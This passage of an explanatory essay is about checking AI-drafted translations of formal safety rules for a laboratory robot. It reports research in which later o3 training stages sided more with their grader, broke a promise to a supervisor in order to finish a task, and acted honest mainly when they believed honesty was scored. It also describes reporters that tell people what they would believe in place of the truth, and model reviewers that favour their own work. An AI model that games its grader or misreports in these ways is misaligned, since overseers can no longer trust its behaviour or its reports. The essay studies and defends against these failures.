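A positive number means the model agrees with the grader. The main results use log-odds instead of percentages so that features that are already very common or very rare remain comparable.

The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in an earlier version of the experiment that mentioned only one party's preference, models inferred that the others probably wanted the same thing. A model that wrote code in the grader's preferred style might then have been trying to help its users.

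Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the later stages sided with the grader more, while their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

In another test, the model faced a choice between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete the work.

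| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model looked much more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A test of a translator's honesty could mislead in the same way if the translator believed that honesty would raise its score.

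To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party, and the method usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to that model's training, and the original model did already favour the grader. Even if the method is somewhat biased towards the grader, a constant bias would not explain a rise during training.

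It also depends on a translation between vocabularies. The documents describe a "grader", and the measurement works only if the model has a matching internal concept. Højmark and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that it does. They argue that any capable model has good reason to represent who scores it, which resembles Wentworth and Lorell's argument about variables that any adequate model must contain.

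These results show that ordinary training for capability can make a model give more weight to its grader's opinion, so engineers shouldn't assume that a translator trained on approval optimizes for accuracy. They don't show that a released model would mistranslate a safety rule, because the o3 versions had no safety training, the tasks were mostly programming, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

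Researchers could adapt the method to test an AI translator by training two copies of it. One copy would learn from documents in which reviewers wrongly believe that Category 3 stops at 100°F, and the other from documents in which reviewers know it extends to 140°F. Both sets of documents would state the regulation correctly, so if the translator is accurate, the two copies should give the same answer.

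### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

That experiment works because the engineers know the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what to do when people don't know it. Their example is a vault whose cameras still show a diamond after a thief has taken it. An AI system that predicts what the cameras will show may represent the theft internally. The aim is to train a "reporter", a second program that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

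The laboratory has the same problem if its new world model is a neural network. Let $z$ be the network's internal state. The reporter has to say whether container 7 is flammable under the old rule, which makes it a translator from the network's vocabulary into the old one. Engineers can train it on containers they have checked. Two quite different reporters could result:

$$r_1(z) = \text{whether the liquid is flammable} \qquad r_2(z) = \text{whether a person would believe it is}$$

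Christiano and colleagues call the first reporter, $r_1$, a direct translator and the second, $r_2$, a human simulator. The engineers know the answer to every training example, so their beliefs are true there and $r_1(z)=r_2(z)$. Any score calculated from those answers is therefore the same for both reporters, however many examples there are.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when people are wrong. Suppose somebody has again topped up container 7's diesel with petrol, and the network represents this. The direct translator answers "flammable", but the human simulator answers "not flammable" because a person with the data sheet would conclude that.

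Engineers could respond by training the reporter on cases where people are mistaken and the engineers know better. For example, they could measure the flashpoints of some mislabelled containers and use those results as the right answers. This would rule out a reporter that imitates somebody reading a data sheet, but the reporter could still imitate somebody with a flashpoint tester. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even for facts nobody can check, so this training doesn't solve their problem. It helps a laboratory much more, since its staff can measure nearly everything the rule mentions. The problem remains for predicates they can't measure, such as "this release will harm people in ten years".

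Another reply is that training may favour the direct translator because it is simpler. It only has to read off a fact the network already represents, whereas the human simulator needs a model of how people think. Developers could encourage this by penalising complicated or slow reporters. Christiano and colleagues answer that if the network's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could take more work than predicting a person's opinion. They were looking for any plausible case in which a method fails, and did not estimate how often such failures would occur.

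Later researchers looked for knowledge inside real language models. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They searched a model's internal activity for a quantity that behaves like a probability of truth, so that

$$p(x) + p(\neg x) \approx 1$$

and it needed no labelled answers. But a person's beliefs can satisfy the same equation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many other features satisfy it too, and in their experiments the method sometimes found the opinion of a character mentioned in the text instead of the truth.

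In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Simple probes trained on the models' internal activity when they answered truthfully could still largely distinguish true statements from false ones when "Bob" appeared. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in accuracy between the two contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used in training. This is evidence that a model can represent a correct answer that it does not give. However, the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, so they could tell when a probe worked. Engineers with a new world model would have to trust the probe in cases where they can't check its answers.

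### Which parts people would review

In an early account of the research that became ARIA's programme, David Dalrymple tries to avoid depending on what AI systems report. People would check the ontology and the specification, written in a formal language they can read, and machines would check the proof that a plan meets the specification. He divides the work this way because scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering designs. People's reactions to simulated outcomes would be used only to find forgotten rules, not as a training target, so an AI system would have no incentive to produce plans that merely look good.

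This division of work is sensible, but it works somewhat less well when the vocabulary changes. If a language model drafts the translation and its developers train it on whether people approve, it is again being trained to win approval, this time for the specification. Dalrymple would address this by drafting specifications with AI assistants that are no smarter than people. That limits what could go wrong, but it may also rule out the models that translate best.

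The amount to review matters too. An expert can compare OSHA's old and new categories in an afternoon. ICD-10-CM has about 70,000 codes, so a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 29 weeks at 40 hours a week. A learned world model might have no readable list of terms to review.

ARIA hopes to make such reviews manageable. As Ammann describes the plans, auditing tools would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and other tools would direct their attention to the decisions that most need it. For the robot, a useful tool would show the reviewer that the old rule bans a bottle of turpentine near a flame and the new one doesn't. Few people shown this example would miss the error, which many might overlook in a formula. The plans include no measurements of how many errors reviewers would catch.

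The plans also cover people who receive a proof from another organisation and need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they have. If a supplier verified the robot with its own definition of "flammable", the laboratory would need that definition as well as the certificate.

### A list of checks for AI-written specifications

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly would let language models draft specifications but not validate them. They list five things to check in every draft. Here is how the unsafe translation of "flammable" as "Categories 1 and 2" would do on each check.

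| Check | Result for "Categories 1 and 2" |
|---|---|
| Correct syntax | Passes |
| Consistent types | Passes, since every liquid either is or is not in those categories |
| Satisfiability | Passes, since a robot can obey the rule |
| Traceability to a requirement | Passes if the draft cites the old rule |
| Agreement with observed behaviour | Passes if the robot has always obeyed the old rule |

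The draft passes every check on Zheng and colleagues' list but still lets the robot take turpentine to a burner. They wrote the list for specifications in general, many of which have no earlier formula to compare with. After a change of vocabulary, an earlier formula exists, so engineers should also compare the extensions of the old and new formulas.

They also recommend that the interface between a neural network and a formal rule state its vocabulary, units and uncertainty, and report "unknown" when the network can't determine a value. A Category 3 liquid with no recorded flashpoint would then appear as unknown, and the "some" translation could treat it as flammable.

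### Independent translations and shared mistakes

Engineers could also have two language models translate the rule separately, then use a solver to search for cases where the translations differ. This is attractive because nobody has to trust either model. If one writes "at or below 100°F" and the other "below 100°F", a person only has to look up which is right.

Using a solver to compare two models' translations helps less when the models make mistakes for the same reason. Suppose each model gets 10 rules in 100 wrong. If the errors are independent, both models will be wrong on about one rule, and the solver will usually detect that error too because the two translations will be wrong in different ways. But if six of each model's ten errors come from a faulty comparison table that both used, they will make the same six mistakes. The solver will find no difference between those translations,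 and the engineers will become more confident in six incorrect rules.

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models' errors may well be even more correlated, since many of the models learned from the same text. Using models from different companies should help a little, but giving them different evidence would probably help more, with one working from the regulation and another from measured flashpoints and the old system's decisions.

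### Review by another model

A language model can also judge a translation. Ye and Yin's 99.5 percent agreement with experts suggests that this can work well. However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's tasks came from its own research and did not involve formal rules, so the effect could differ in size here. Still, a model that compares its own translation with a chemist's may choose its own even when the chemist is right. Removing the names might not prevent this if the model favours a style like its own.

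The two results are compatible. For each formula in Ye and Yin's test, the reviewer had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, which leaves much less room for taste than choosing the better of two long pieces of work.

Engineers can ask an AI reviewer for a counterexample instead of an opinion. Anyone can check an answer like "turpentine, 95°F, banned by the old rule and allowed by the new one" in a minute, whatever the reviewer's skill or motives. Engineers learn much less if the reviewer answers "the translation is correct". A model's objections can therefore be useful even when its approval is not, and engineers lose little by asking several models for counterexamples.

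The checks fail in different places, so it makes sense to combine them.

| Check | An error it would miss |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | Any mistake in the statement that the proof establishes |
| Restating the formula in English | "Flammable" keeps its name but covers different liquids |
| Solver comparison of the old and new rules | The correspondence confuses flashpoint with boiling point |
| Two independent translations | Both translators relied on the same faulty table |
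| Review by another model | A mistake that the reviewer would also have made |
| Human review of the definitions | One wrong code among 70,000 |
| Measuring reward-seeking | A tendency that appears only in tasks nobody tested |
| Probes of a model's internal state | The probe finds what people believe instead of what is true |

Most of these checks could miss a mistake in the correspondence, because the solver assumes the correspondence is correct and two translators may make the same mistake. Engineers who have only a few hours of an expert's time should probably use most of it to have the expert check the correspondence against both measured samples and the documents that the translator used.
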